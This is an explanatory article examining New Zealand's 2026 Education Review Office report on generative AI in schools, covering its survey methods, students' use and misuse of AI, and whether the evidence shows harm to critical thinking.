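# New Zealand's 2026 report on AI and critical thinking in schools

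## What is the report and how was it made?

*Ready or not* is a national review of how New Zealand schools use and manage generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images, music, video or code on request. The Education Review Office (ERO), the government agency that evaluates schools, published it on 30 July 2026. Its 16 findings cover how school leaders, teachers and students use AI, what rules schools have for it, and how people in schools believe it is affecting teaching and learning. ERO drew mainly on surveys and interviews from the first school term of 2026, and none of the evidence comes from tests of what students can do.

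The Otago Daily Times ran a story from the public broadcaster RNZ under the headline "‘It’s addictive’: AI ‘damaging’ critical thinking in schools, report finds". The Education Review Office (ERO) uses milder wording in *Ready or not*. In both the executive summary and the short summary edition, ERO writes that AI can reduce workload and could support learning, but that it also heard "concerns about potential negative impacts" on students and on skills like critical thinking. The headline presents this potential harm as a finding. It has some basis, since 57 percent of the teachers who answered said AI had harmed students' critical thinking, and ERO put a version of that result in a heading, but the newspaper headline omits that this is the teachers' opinion. The word "addictive" came from one primary school student.

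The Education Review Office (ERO)'s media release for the report, *Most NZ principals, teachers, students using AI* (2026), leads with a call for a national framework and better guidance. It does not contain the phrase "critical thinking". The closest it comes is a remark by David Ferguson, the head of ERO, that without consistent guidance AI can "do the thinking" for students. Waatea News' *AI Now Common in New Zealand Classrooms* also leads with the framework, as does *Teacher voice critical in developing national guidance on AI in education* (2026), from the teachers' union NZEI Te Riu Roa.

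### Schools, year levels and qualifications

The Education Review Office (ERO) reviews individual schools and publishes national reviews of single topics, including this one. It doesn't run schools or decide what they teach. The Ministry of Education issues guidance to schools, and the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) sets the rules for the national school qualification, so ERO's nine recommendations are proposals that other parts of government would have to take up. On the day of the release, ERO told readers of its newsletter that it would take over regulatory functions from the Ministry on 1 September 2026, including those for early childhood education and private schools.

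New Zealand schools largely govern themselves. Each state school has its own board, and the board and principal turn broad national guidance into local rules. The Ministry encourages schools to write an AI policy but does not require one. The report's national percentages therefore combine students whose schools forbid AI without a teacher's permission with students whose teachers have never mentioned it, so they do not describe the effect of any one way of using AI.

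Primary schooling covers Years 1 to 8, about ages 5 to 12, and includes the intermediate schools that some children attend for Years 7 and 8. Secondary schooling covers Years 9 to 13. In Years 11 to 13, most students work towards the National Certificate of Educational Achievement (NCEA). Some NCEA assessment is external, mainly national examinations. The rest is internal, which means the school sets and marks the work, and students may do it over several weeks and partly at home. All of it must be authentic, meaning the student's own.

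Secondary teachers have to judge whether students' work for internal assessment is authentic, and AI makes that harder. This gives them a reason to dislike AI that has little to do with how students think. In ERO's survey, 13 percent of secondary teachers said AI had made their job harder, compared with 1 percent of primary teachers, and more than half of the secondary teachers said they now spent more time checking that work was genuine. Some of that irritation could plausibly have affected their answers about learning.

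"Critical thinking" usually means questioning information, weighing evidence and using reason to form one's own judgement. ERO uses the phrase throughout the report without defining it. The concerns it records roughly fit the usual meaning. Teachers described students who accept an AI answer, or edit it lightly, when they should be questioning it or building on it. But students, parents and teachers may have understood the phrase differently when they answered.

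### Who took part

The review covered English-medium state and state-integrated schools with students in Year 5 or above. State-integrated schools are mostly religious schools that joined the state system and kept their special character. The review left out private schools, schools that teach mainly in te reo Māori (the Māori language), and children in the first four years of school. ERO does, however, quote students from Māori-medium units. The "primary students" in the report are therefore roughly nine to twelve years old.

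ERO studied the use of AI for teaching and learning in a school context, including homework, but not students' personal use outside school, such as chatting with an AI companion. It acknowledged worries about bullying and deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) but did not study them.

The surveys drew 3,807 responses from four groups, including parents and whānau (the Māori word for extended family). ERO calls this the biggest survey of the country's education sector on AI to date. Researchers also held interviews and focus groups with 129 people and visited eight case-study schools. ERO reviewed New Zealand and international research, spoke with experts and used administrative data on schools' use of AI.

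ERO does not publish how many respondents in each group came from primary and secondary schools, but its percentages allow a rough estimate. For example, 65 percent of primary teachers, 46 percent of secondary teachers and 55 percent of all teachers said AI had made their job easier. If *p* is the share of surveyed teachers who were from primary schools, then 65*p* + 46(1 − *p*) = 55, so *p* is about 0.47. The same arithmetic on other questions gives estimates for the other groups.

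| Group | Survey responses | Estimated share from primary schools |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,587 | about two-thirds |
| Parents and whānau | 889 | a little under half |
| Teachers | 859 | about half |
| School leaders | 472 | about three-quarters |

The estimates are approximate because ERO rounds its percentages, but the differences between the groups are too large for rounding to explain. As a result, overall figures for students lean towards children under 13, while overall figures for teachers do not lean towards primary schools. Comparing the two therefore partly compares secondary schools with primary schools. It is safer to compare teachers and students separately for primary and secondary schools, which the report usually makes possible.

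ERO's percentages normally come from surveys, while "we heard" marks what people told its researchers in interviews and on visits. These accounts can explain a survey result or raise something that no one thought to put in a questionnaire. They don't show how common a view is, because ERO does not say how many of the 129 held it. ERO also does not explain how it chose the eight schools. The two it describes at length as examples of good practice are both large urban schools in well-off communities, and other schools may find them hard to copy.

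### Recruitment, weighting and wording

The report does not state how many people the Education Review Office (ERO) invited, how it reached them, or what share replied, which makes it hard to judge how well the answers represent all teachers or all students. The opening page of *AI in schools*, ERO's online questionnaire for leaders, says that taking part was voluntary and that declining had no consequences for the leader or the school, so the leaders, at least, selected themselves. The mix of respondents would differ somewhat depending on whether ERO wrote to every eligible school or only a sample, and whether teachers got the link from their principal or from somewhere else.

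ERO also does not say whether each of the 472 leaders answered for a different school, yet it often reports leaders' answers as figures for schools. For instance, it writes that nearly half of secondary schools have a policy, when nearly half of secondary leaders reported one. The two are the same only if one leader answered for each school.

Analysts usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting it. If primary teachers make up two-thirds of all the teachers in question but only half of those who replied, they count each primary teacher's answer more heavily until the proportions match. ERO does not say whether it did this. If it did, the shares in the table are already weighted. If not, weighting to two-thirds primary teachers would raise the share who found their job easier from 55 to 59 percent. The shift would be larger on questions where the two levels of schooling differ more,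 such as critical thinking.

The report does not reproduce the questions either. In the leader questionnaire, ERO explained AI more broadly than it does in the report, telling leaders that AI use "may include using software features that analyse data, reword text ...". A principal who used a software feature to reword an email could reasonably report using AI. That makes the 93 percent rate of use among leaders easier to believe but rather less impressive. If students were given the same definition, they could also have counted a spelling helper or the automatic summary at the top of a search page.

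The missing question wording matters most for the questions about effects. ERO describes the answers on critical thinking in several ways: that AI "has had a negative effect", that AI is making critical thinking worse, and, in its list of findings, that teachers "report concerns" about the effect of "current, unplanned use". These claims differ, because a teacher could be concerned about unplanned use without believing that it had already caused harm. ERO's descriptions do not show which claim teachers were asked about, or whether the questions were about their own students or students in general.

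Some of the report's headings also need checking against the text below them. According to one heading, around one in five leaders have no policy on teachers' use of AI in assessment, but according to the paragraph below it, 23 percent do have one. This looks like an editing error and does not cast doubt on the data, but it is a reason to take figures from the body of the report.

ERO also told leaders on the questionnaire's opening page that it might use Microsoft Copilot, a generative AI assistant, to help find themes in written answers. ERO does not say in the report whether it did.

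### What the margin of error covers

Pollsters usually attach a margin of error to a percentage. ERO gives none, but it is easy to work out what one would be. Take the 57 percent of 859 teachers, and suppose that ERO had drawn those teachers by lot from a list of every eligible teacher, and that every one of them had replied. The 95 percent margin would be

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 859) ≈ 0.033,

or about 3.3 percentage points either way. If ERO repeated the draw many times, and put a range of that width around each result, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true share for all teachers. For this draw the range runs from roughly 54 to 60 percent. On that reading a majority of teachers do see harm, and the luck of the draw is an unlikely explanation for the result.

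However, this calculation assumes that the teachers who replied were a random sample. The margin covers only the error from random sampling, not the error from some teachers being more likely to reply than others. In a hypothetical survey sent to 10,000 teachers, 4,500 think AI harms critical thinking and 5,500 do not. The worried teachers are keener to respond, so 490 of them (about 11 percent) reply, compared with 369 of the others (about 7 percent). Of these 859 replies, 57 percent report harm, although the true share among all 10,000 teachers is 45 percent. The formula still gives a margin of 3.3 points, which leaves the true share well outside the range.

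These numbers are invented, and the bias could just as easily be in the other direction. A survey about AI may appeal to enthusiasts, in which case 57 percent would be too low. A larger sample would not help, because ten times as many replies at the same two response rates would give the same wrong answer with a narrower margin of error. The response rate and a comparison of those who replied with those who did not would help, but the report contains neither.

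A second, smaller problem is that if many of the replies came from the same few schools, they would not be fully independent, because colleagues share students, rules and staffroom conversations. Statisticians allow for this by widening the margin of error. If clustering doubled the variance, the margin would grow from 3.3 points to about 4.7. For smaller groups, the margin is wide even without this adjustment. By the estimate above, about a quarter of the leaders, fewer than 120 people, came from secondary schools, so a figure near 50 percent for them would have a margin of about nine points.

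The same caution applies to the p-values in ERO's footnotes. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. ERO gives p-values for findings such as primary teachers who plan lessons with AI being three times as likely to say it makes their job easier. It does not name the test it used or say whether it allowed for other differences between the teachers. A small p-value makes chance a poor explanation of a pattern among the people who replied, but it does not correct for any bias in who replied.

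### Why the survey cannot establish cause

Even if every eligible teacher in the country had replied and exactly 57 percent had reported harm, the survey would establish only what teachers believe, not whether AI had changed how students think. ERO partly acknowledges this by introducing its chapter on learning as one about "perceived impacts".

Survey answers are good evidence for much of the report, since a principal knows whether she uses AI and whether her school has a policy. They are weaker evidence of AI's effect on someone else's thinking, which nobody observes directly. Adults can be wrong even about whether a child uses AI. Only 14 percent of parents and whānau of primary children believed that their child used AI for schoolwork, and another 39 percent were unsure, while about three-quarters of the primary students reported using it. The parents and students surveyed may not have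 come from the same families, but sampling is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Teachers are better placed than parents to judge AI's effect on students. They read students' work every week and can ask students to explain it, so their judgement has some value as evidence. But judging whether AI has had an effect requires comparing students now with how they were before, or how they would have been without AI, and the survey included neither comparison. ERO surveyed teachers once, in Term 1, which runs from about the start of February to early April. Many teachers would have known their new classes for only a few weeks by then, and would have had to compare them with earlier classes from memory. Schools were also bringing in a new curriculum, as ERO notes several times, so AI was not the only thing that had changed.

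Comparing heavy and light AI users within the survey would not solve the problem, because the two groups of students differ in other ways. One teacher told ERO that struggling students go straight to AI. If that is generally true, weak thinking and heavy use will occur together even if AI has harmed no one. The lesson-planning result has the same weakness. Planning with AI may make a teacher's job easier, or teachers who find AI easy may be the ones who keep planning with it. A single round of survey answers cannot show which explanation is right. To test AI's effect on students, researchers would have to randomly assign students to use AI or not, then test both groups on the same problems without AI.

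## How do New Zealand students use AI for schoolwork?

About three in four students told the Education Review Office that they use AI for schoolwork. This figure depends on what students recognise as AI and what they are willing to admit.

Twenty-six percent of primary students and 18 percent of secondary students said they do not use AI. More than half at each level said they like using it for schoolwork. In the summary edition, the Education Review Office reports that 58 percent of primary students and 77 percent of secondary students are teaching themselves to use it.

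The primary figure is surprisingly high given that many AI tools require users to be at least 13 or supervised by an adult, and most of these students are younger than that. ERO also heard that primary teachers manage AI closely and that younger children seldom use it independently. Part of the explanation is that many primary students use AI built into other software, such as search engines, learning platforms and design programs, without needing to open a chatbot. One primary student told ERO that using AI is "basically like google". However, ERO notes in its guide for primary schools that some students of intermediate age use generative AI tools directly despite the age limits, and that they often learn how from each other.

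### What students use it for

The table gives the percentage of students who said they use AI for each task, first for learning in general and then for assessments and tests.

| Task | Learning: all | Learning: primary | Learning: secondary | Assessments: all | Assessments: primary | Assessments: secondary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 65 | 62 | 72 | 52 | 51 | 53 |
| Generating ideas | 57 | 54 | 63 | 44 | 44 | 45 |
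| Checking work | 53 | 45 | 66 | 43 | 38 | 52 |
| Solving problems | 43 | 39 | 50 | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| Understanding content | 42 | 37 | 51 | 34 | 33 | 41 |
| Help with language | 41 | 38 | 48 | 32 | 29 | 38 |
| Summarising | 37 | 30 | 50 | 29 | 24 | 37 |
| Writing paragraphs or essays | 34 | 30 | 41 | 25 | 24 | 28 |

The overall figures lean towards primary students, who gave most of the answers.

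When using AI for learning, primary and secondary students differ most in checking work and summarising. Secondary students told ERO that they paste paragraphs or whole drafts into AI tools and ask for more formal wording or a check that the answer is complete. They also paste in textbook passages and ask for a simpler explanation before starting a task. Some use AI to draw up study timetables. Younger children mostly want help with spelling, punctuation or unfamiliar words, and some have the software read texts aloud.

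Half of primary students reported using AI to make images and music, compared with 31 percent of secondary students. This was the only use that ERO found to be more common in primary schools. Some older students disapprove, and one argued that AI should stay out of music and art because it makes the work less authentic. Secondary students said they use AI more in subjects with a lot of writing, such as English.

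Thirty-four percent of students reported having AI write paragraphs or essays, the use that most obviously replaces their own work. In primary schools, the examples ERO heard were mainly short pieces of text that children generate inside other programs. Secondary students described getting essay structures, opening paragraphs, arguments and, in some cases, full drafts.

These percentages count students, not how often they use AI, so a student who has had AI write one paragraph counts the same as one who does it every week. The categories also don't show whether the student or the AI did the thinking. A student who uses AI for "finding information" may be looking up the year of the Treaty of Waitangi or copying out the answer to a homework question. ERO concludes that students at all year levels describe AI mainly as a way to support their learning, not replace it. That is a fair account of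 what students say, but these figures cannot confirm that they use AI that way.

One student gives an AI tool their own work together with exemplars, which are sample answers that earned Excellence, the top NCEA grade, and asks for the steps that would bring the work up to that standard. A good tutor might give the same help. It can be hard to tell whether this is feedback or ghostwriting, because that depends on what the tool produces and how much of it the student copies. A survey question about "checking work" would not distinguish between the two.

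### Assessments

Students use AI less for assessments than for everyday learning, and the drop is larger among secondary students. The share of secondary students who use it to find information is 19 percentage points lower for assessments, and the share who use it for ideas is 18 points lower. For primary students, the differences are 11 and 10 points. As a result, primary and secondary students use AI at almost the same rates for several assessment tasks, although secondary students use it much more for everyday learning. Students and teachers told ERO that school policies, classroom norms and the need for work to be authentic affect when students use AI.

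Similar shares of primary students (24 percent) and secondary students (28 percent) have AI write essays for assessments, but the tasks and the stakes differ. A primary school assessment is usually a short task supervised by a teacher, and its main purpose is to guide teaching. In Years 11 to 13, an assessment can be a long report that counts towards NCEA.

### Two sets of figures for rule-breaking

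ERO asked students whether they had used AI in ways they knew they shouldn't. It has published two incompatible answers for assessments.

| Where the figure appears | What it describes | Primary | Secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading of Finding 11, and the media release | Misuse for assessments | one in five | two in five |
| Text below that heading, and the body of the full report | Misuse for assessments or tests | 11 percent | 19 percent |
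| Finding 12, and the body of the full report | Misuse for learning or schoolwork | 19 percent | 38 percent |

The most likely explanation is that someone rounded the learning figures, 19 and 38 percent, and mislabelled them as assessment figures. The overall figures support this. ERO reports that 14 percent of all students had knowingly misused AI for assessments and 26 percent had done so for learning. If the primary and secondary figures for assessments were about 20 and 40 percent, the overall figure would have to fall between them, but 14 percent is too low. It does fall between 11 and 19 percent, and the overall learning figure of 26 percent falls between 19 and 38.

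The mistake roughly doubles the apparent rate of cheating in assessments, and it appears where people are most likely to see it. The Education Review Office used the wrong version in its media release as evidence that schools are struggling to protect academic integrity. The mistake is also in the full report's executive summary and at the start of the chapter on students. On 26 August 2026, almost four weeks after publication, the office's web version of the summary still had the uncorrected heading directly above the figures that contradict it.

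The Education Review Office (ERO) makes a smaller error of the same kind under Finding 14, where it writes that 14 percent of students are unsure whether they have misused AI "for schoolwork". In the body of the report, that figure is about assessments. ERO keeps its questionnaires in a technical appendix and its survey tables in separate workbooks, so both errors should be easy to trace and fix.

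### How much rule-breaking is there?

According to the figures in the body of the report, misuse is about twice as common in everyday learning as in assessments. Students may have fewer chances to misuse AI under supervision, or more to lose, or they may be less willing to admit to cheating in a test. The figure for learning in secondary schools is still high, at 38 percent. If that is a share of all secondary students, including those who never use AI, then nearly half of those who use AI misuse it in their learning.

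The question covers only misuse that students recognise. A further 17 percent of primary students and 9 percent of secondary students were unsure whether their use of AI in assessments had been inappropriate. Together with those who admitted misuse, they make up 28 percent of students at both levels, so primary and secondary students are equally likely to say they have kept within the rules. Secondary students who have broken the rules are more likely to know it, which fits with what ERO heard about unclear expectations in primary schools.

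The answers about essays also suggest that students and schools see the rules differently. ERO writes that schools generally do not permit AI in assessments or tests, yet a quarter of students said they use AI to write essays for assessments, and only 14 percent admitted to misuse. Even if all the admitted misuse involved essays, at least 11 percent of students use AI this way without regarding it as clearly wrong. Some of them may be right, since the rules for internal NCEA work vary from one standard to another. Others may have been thinking of a practice essay, or may not know the rules. The 25 percent is therefore not a rate of cheating, although some cheating is probably missing from the 14 percent who admitted misuse.

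### Why students break the rules

Students gave their reasons for using AI in ERO's interviews and focus groups, so there are no percentages for them. For assessments, students talked mostly about time and grades. They use AI when they are struggling to finish, when several deadlines fall together, or when they want a better result than they expect to get alone. For everyday work, they said they use it to get through tasks that feel repetitive or cover material they believe they already understand. They may be wrong about how well they understand it, and practice is one way to find out.

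Primary students have less to gain from cheating, and what the Education Review Office (ERO) heard about them sounds more like experimentation. They generate images, or play with AI when they should be working. But teachers also described students using AI during e-asTTle, a diagnostic test of basic skills. A child gains very little from a false score on such a test, and the teacher loses the information it was meant to provide. At one school in ERO's primary guide, teachers found that some students were tempted to have AI produce work they thought was better than they could do themselves. A primary student gave a harsher explanation: "When people can’t be bothered thinking for themselves, they’ll use AI."

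Many students feel uneasy about AI even where it may be allowed. Some avoid it because it feels like cheating, or because the result does not feel like their own work. Others worry about becoming dependent on it. Some primary students said using it in a way that went against the purpose of a task "wouldn’t feel right". One secondary student described a stigma, a sense of "cheaping out on the actual study", but had come to think AI was useful for gathering sources and asking about things an internet search had not cleared up.

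This stigma probably prevents some misuse. It also gives students a reason to under-report misuse, even in a survey, so the true rates may well be higher than the published ones.

### What parents know

Parents' estimates of AI use are far below what students report, in both primary and secondary schools. Among parents and whānau of secondary students, 36 percent believed their child used AI for schoolwork and 27 percent were unsure. Even among those with a child in Year 11 or above, only 45 percent believed it.

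The unsure parents do not account for the whole gap between parents' and students' answers. Even if every unsure parent had a child who used AI, the total would be 53 percent for primary schools (the 14 percent who believed their child used it plus the 39 percent who were unsure) and 63 percent for secondary schools, compared with the 74 and 82 percent of students who report using it. Unless the families who replied were unusual, some parents who thought their child did not use AI were mistaken.

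The survey's wording may explain some of the gap. The Education Review Office (ERO) told parents in the questionnaire's introduction that the questions would be "about what happens at your child's school". Its primary guide also describes the 39 percent as unsure whether their children were using AI "at school". Parents thinking of the classroom could truthfully answer no even if their child used AI for homework. However, the parent questionnaire defined AI about as broadly as the leaders' questionnaire did, which should have raised the parents' figures.

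At least one school invited any parent to take the survey through a link on its website. St Peters Gore's *Ero Research Centre* (2026), a notice dated 4 March, said the survey would take five minutes. Parents who respond to an invitation like that may be more interested in AI than most, and if so, parents in general could know even less about their children's use of AI.

### What teachers see

Primary teachers report far less AI use than their students do. About 10 to 12 percent said that students use AI to generate ideas, written content or creative work. Among primary students, 54 percent said they use it for ideas, 30 percent for writing and 50 percent for images or music. But 51 percent of secondary teachers said students generate ideas and written content with AI, which ERO calls "broadly aligned" with what students reported.

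That comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because one figure is a share of teachers and the other is a share of students. A secondary teacher may teach a hundred students or more, so if 41 percent of secondary students have AI write paragraphs or essays, nearly every secondary teacher must have some of them in class. Only half of teachers report it, so either teachers are missing much of it or students are doing it in other subjects.

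Among secondary teachers, 77 percent said they come across inappropriate use of AI at least occasionally, while 38 percent of secondary students admitted to misusing it for learning. These figures are not directly comparable, because a teacher needs only one offender among all their students to answer yes. Teachers may also count things that students do not know are against the rules.

In primary schools, 27 percent of teachers had come across misuse, and only 4 percent said it happened frequently or very frequently. Here the arithmetic suggests that teachers miss a lot. In a class of 25 where each child has a 19 percent chance of having misused AI for learning, the chance that no one has done so is

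0.81²⁵ ≈ 0.005,

or about one class in 200. Real classes are not so uniform. Some of the teachers may have taught younger children, and a student may have broken the rules at home or in an earlier year. But it is hard to get from one class in 200 to the 73 percent of primary teachers who had never come across misuse without supposing that much of it goes unnoticed.

An earlier, small survey suggests that a lot of this use happens at home. The New Zealand Council for Educational Research (NZCER) surveyed 147 students and 266 teachers, according to RNZ (2025). Primary students reported using AI more outside school than inside it, for things like drawing pictures, fixing their writing and getting ideas for homework. This would help explain why teachers miss it, though not why parents do. Most of the students were unsure of their school's rules, and many thought AI was "a bit like cheating".

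### Which students do teachers catch?

Only 6 percent of secondary students said a teacher had caught them misusing AI. That is roughly one in six of those who admit to misuse if ERO asked all secondary students, or about one in seventeen if it asked only those who had misused AI. Yet 62 percent of secondary students think teachers would probably catch a student who misused AI. ERO found that students are more cautious when they expect teachers to notice, so this belief may be preventing more misuse than detection does.

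Some students know how to lower the risk of getting caught using AI. One told the Education Review Office (ERO) that students can log in to a home account, although a teacher may still spot the open tabs, and that older teachers are less likely to notice. Others rework AI text until it sounds like their own. Students have plenty of opportunity to use AI in internal assessments, and ERO acknowledges in its guide for secondary schools that teachers find it hard to detect reliably there.

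Students who read and write well are better at hiding their AI use. Teachers often recognise AI by comparing a piece of work with the student's usual writing. A strong writer can edit the AI's text to match the rest of a fluent essay. A student with weaker literacy is more likely to hand in the text unedited, and it will differ much more from their usual work. Teachers may then ask the student to explain it, and one teacher said that students who had relied on AI often "crumble" under follow-up questions. So when two students break the same rule to the same extent, the weaker writer is more likely to get a warning or a Not Achieved grade.

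This account is plausible, but it rests on what teachers and students told the Education Review Office (ERO), not on a count of who broke the rules and who got caught. ERO calls the unequal treatment a risk in the body of the report, but makes a stronger claim in the summary, where it writes that skilled students' harder-to-detect use "is creating an equity gap".

If the account is right, teachers' impressions of who uses AI are also less reliable. A teacher who mostly catches weak writers will come to associate AI with weak writers. The teacher who told ERO that struggling students go straight to AI may have been right that they use it most, or may only have noticed the students whose use is easiest to see. Teachers could also wrongly suspect honest students, since a weak writer whose work suddenly improves, perhaps with permitted help on spelling and grammar, looks much like one who has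 cheated.

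## Does the report show that AI damages critical thinking?

No, the report shows that many people in New Zealand schools, especially secondary teachers, believe AI is harming students' critical thinking. ERO did not measure critical thinking itself, and the apparent size of the problem depends heavily on whether one asks teachers, parents or students.

### What each group reported

The Education Review Office found that 57 percent of teachers, 34 percent of parents and whānau, and 21 percent of students thought AI had negatively affected students' critical thinking. The table shows the percentages by level of schooling.

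| Group | Worse | Better | No change or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary teachers | 41 | 18 | 41 |
| Secondary teachers | 72 | 12 | 16 |
| Parents and whānau, primary | 35 | 13 | 52 |
| Parents and whānau, secondary | 33 | 19 | 48 |
| Primary students | about 16 | about 18 | 66 |
| Secondary students | 32 | 18 | 50 |

For most groups, the last column is 100 percent minus the other two. ERO reports that 33 percent of primary students were unsure and 33 percent saw no effect, but not how the other 34 percent split. The estimates of 16 and 18 percent are based on the overall figure of 21 percent and the fact that about two-thirds of the students were at primary school.

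Secondary teachers stand out, both because so many of them report harm and because so few have no firm view. In every other group, at least two in five people saw no change or were unsure. (In its summary edition, ERO gives 71 percent for secondary teachers instead of 72, which makes no practical difference.)

The Education Review Office also writes in the summary that parents and students are divided over AI's effects on learning, with "relatively even distributions" of positive, negative and neutral answers. That is not quite right for critical thinking, where about twice as many parents see harm as benefit, and the ratio among secondary students is 32 to 18.

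ERO does not say whether students who never use AI answered this question. If they did, most presumably reported no change, so the share of AI users reporting harm would be higher. In secondary schools, where 82 percent of students use AI, it could be as high as 39 percent (32 ÷ 82).

In interviews, students and adults described much the same problem. Some students called AI an "easy way out", and secondary students said it could become a crutch while their thinking skills were still developing. Other students said it gave them ideas and perspectives that took their own thinking further. Some primary teachers thought quick feedback from AI could help children learn to think critically, if the children used AI with a purpose.

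### How the mix of teachers affects the 57 percent

The overall figure for teachers is an average of two very different numbers, so it depends on how many teachers of each kind replied. By the same arithmetic as before, about half of them were from secondary schools. If 60 percent had been from primary schools, and teachers at each level had given exactly the same answers, the overall figure would have been

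0.6 × 41 + 0.4 × 72 ≈ 53 percent.

With two-thirds from primary schools it would have been 51 percent, and with more than about 71 percent it would have dropped below half.

The right figure depends on which teachers ERO wanted the survey to represent, and the report does not give a national split between primary and secondary teachers. If the survey was meant to represent all teachers, primary teachers are probably the larger group, because primary schooling has eight year levels and secondary schooling has five. But the review was about students in Year 5 and above. If the survey was meant to represent only those students' teachers, a roughly even split is reasonable, because it would cover four primary year levels and five secondary ones.

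ERO's statement that more than half of teachers see harm is weaker than it looks. The figure is 53 percent, so a margin of error of three points would put the low end at about half, even if the sample were random. The finding for secondary teachers is much stronger, because 72 percent would still be a majority with any plausible margin of error. Most primary teachers did not report harm. Anyone quoting the survey would do better to give the primary and secondary figures separately.

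Sample mix also affects the comparison between teachers and students, because most of the students who answered were from primary schools. If the students had been split between primary and secondary in the same proportions as the teachers, about 24 percent of them would have reported harm instead of 21 percent. The gap between teachers and students would have shrunk from 36 percentage points to 33, so sample mix accounts for little of it.

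### Why teachers and students disagree

Experienced teachers have a clear advantage over students because they have set similar tasks to many classes and can remember how students handled them before AI was common. A 14-year-old has no earlier class to compare with and has also changed a great deal since then. Students' finished work may well be better than before, and they can take that as a sign that their thinking has improved. The Education Review Office suggests that students may miss the effects when it writes that impacts "may not always be visible" to the people using the tools.

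This could be true, but the survey gives no way to check it. A reader could use the same argument to dismiss any student who reports no harm while believing every student who reports some. Teachers can also misjudge AI's effects, because they miss much of the AI use that students report and are likely to notice mainly the clumsiest. If a student uses AI to test an argument and then writes a better essay, the teacher may see only that the student has improved.

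Teachers and students may also mean different things by a negative effect. A student who pastes in an AI answer has not thought critically about that task, but this doesn't mean the student has become less able to think critically without AI. Most of what teachers described to ERO, such as students accepting an answer or editing it lightly, was a lack of critical thinking on a particular piece of work. A loss of ability is more serious and takes longer to establish. Secondary leaders worried that students might pass subjects without developing the underlying skills, but said it may be too early to tell.

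Parents' answers don't consistently support the idea that students fail to notice their own decline. In secondary schools, parents and students report harm at almost the same rate (33 and 32 percent), and only teachers differ. In primary schools, parents (35 percent) are much closer to teachers (41 percent) than to students (about 16 percent).

But parents' answers are weak evidence, because many of them cannot have been about their own child's schoolwork. Only 14 percent of primary parents believed their child used AI for schoolwork. Even if all of them reported harm, another 21 percent of primary parents reported harm without believing this, assuming the Education Review Office (ERO) put both questions to the same parents. Those parents must have been thinking of other children, of AI use outside schoolwork, or of AI in general. ERO told parents in the questionnaire's introduction that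 it wanted to know "what you think about use of AI for teaching and learning", which invites a general opinion.

Students may also be quicker to see a danger to others than to themselves. At the end of 2024, NZCER asked students in four primary schools whether using AI "too much" can get in the way of children learning by themselves. RNZ reported that between 38 and 74 percent agreed, depending on the school. In ERO's survey, only 16 percent of students said AI was harming their own independent learning. The questions are too different for a direct comparison, since almost anything can do harm if used "too much". A student can consistently believe that heavy use is harmful and that their own use is fine.

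Secondary teachers in England and New Zealand give similar answers. In *State of education*, the National Education Union's 2026 survey of its members, 66 percent of secondary teachers said they had seen critical thinking decline because of AI, more than twice the share of primary teachers. This makes it less likely that ERO's result comes from how it recruited teachers. However, the union asked about a decline and its cause in a single question, and teachers in both countries could share a mistaken impression.

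### Can people judge AI's effect on others?

ERO's survey contains one useful test of how well people judge AI's effect on someone else. Ninety percent of school leaders said AI was making it easier for teachers to do their job, while 55 percent of teachers said it had made their own job easier. Leaders came mostly from primary schools, where teachers are more positive, but this explains little of the gap, since the teachers' figure would have risen only to about 60 percent if three-quarters of them had been from primary schools.

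Teachers know better than school leaders whether AI has made teachers' work easier. Leaders may be too optimistic, perhaps because nearly all of them use AI and assume it helps teachers as much as it helps them. If leaders can misjudge teachers they work with every day, teachers can also misjudge their students, and they could be either too optimistic or too pessimistic.

It is also possible that nobody is wrong. Suppose a principal has 20 teachers and AI has made the job easier for 11 of them, or 55 percent. The principal can reasonably say that AI is making teachers' jobs easier, and if every school were like this, 100 percent of leaders would say so. Similarly, if a secondary teacher has 100 students and AI has harmed the critical thinking of 32 of them, the teacher would be right to report a negative effect. Every secondary teacher could report harm even though about two-thirds of students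 had suffered none.

So the 57 percent does not mean that AI has harmed 57 percent of students. The teachers' and students' figures are also less contradictory than they first appear, because teachers were describing groups and students were mostly describing themselves. On workload, teachers could settle whether their own jobs were easier. Students cannot settle whether their own thinking has got worse, so the survey has no group whose answers on critical thinking can be used to check the others.

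### Independent learning and creative thinking

ERO also asked the same groups about two other skills. Their answers help show whether teachers are worried about something specific or just dislike AI. The figures are percentages.

| Group | Independent learning: better | Independent learning: worse | Creative thinking: better | Creative thinking: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All teachers | 46 | 24 | 21 | 54 |
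| Primary teachers | 43 | 17 | 23 | 41 |
| Secondary teachers | 49 | 30 | 19 | 66 |
| All parents and whānau | 29 | 25 | 19 | 29 |
| Parents and whānau, primary | 23 | 26 | 13 | 29 |
| Parents and whānau, secondary | 33 | 25 | 23 | 28 |
| All students | 26 | 16 | 24 | 21 |
| Primary students | not given | not given | 24 | 15 |
| Secondary students | 22 (probably 33) | 33 (probably 22) | 23 | 33 |

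The Education Review Office seems to have swapped the two figures for secondary students on independent learning. It writes that secondary students report both positive and negative effects more often than primary students do. But if only 22 percent of secondary students were positive, about 28 percent of primary students would have to be positive to produce the overall 26 percent, which would contradict that statement. If the two figures are switched, about 22 percent of primary students were positive and 13 percent negative, which is consistent with it.

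Nearly twice as many teachers see a benefit to independent learning as see harm, so general hostility to AI cannot explain their answers about critical thinking. In secondary schools, 72 percent of teachers reported harm to critical thinking and 49 percent reported a benefit to independent learning. These add up to 121 percent, so at least 21 percent must have reported both the harm and the benefit, assuming the same teachers answered both questions.

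"Independent learning" can mean learning without a teacher or learning without help, which may partly explain how AI could make students more independent and less critical. A student who asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis is doing only the first. Secondary students told ERO that they turn to AI when teachers don't provide enough resources, which is independence from the teacher. Teachers and students also described people who cannot finish work without AI, so they lack independence in the second sense. ERO's list of independent learning skills includes persistence and problem solving, and a student could lose both while needing the teacher less.

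Teachers gave similar answers about creative thinking and critical thinking. The share of primary teachers who see harm is 41 percent for both skills. Some teachers may have had the same worry both times, that AI does the part of the work that is supposed to be difficult.

Primary students disagree with them more clearly about creative thinking, with 24 percent saying AI has made theirs better and 15 percent saying it has made it worse. ERO suggests that students may feel more creative because AI lets them produce things quickly. When a child types a sentence and gets back a picture of a dragon, it is hard to say how much of the imagining was the child's. Some primary students also told ERO that they had less energy and motivation to be creative now that they were used to AI doing work for them.

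### Does it matter how students use AI?

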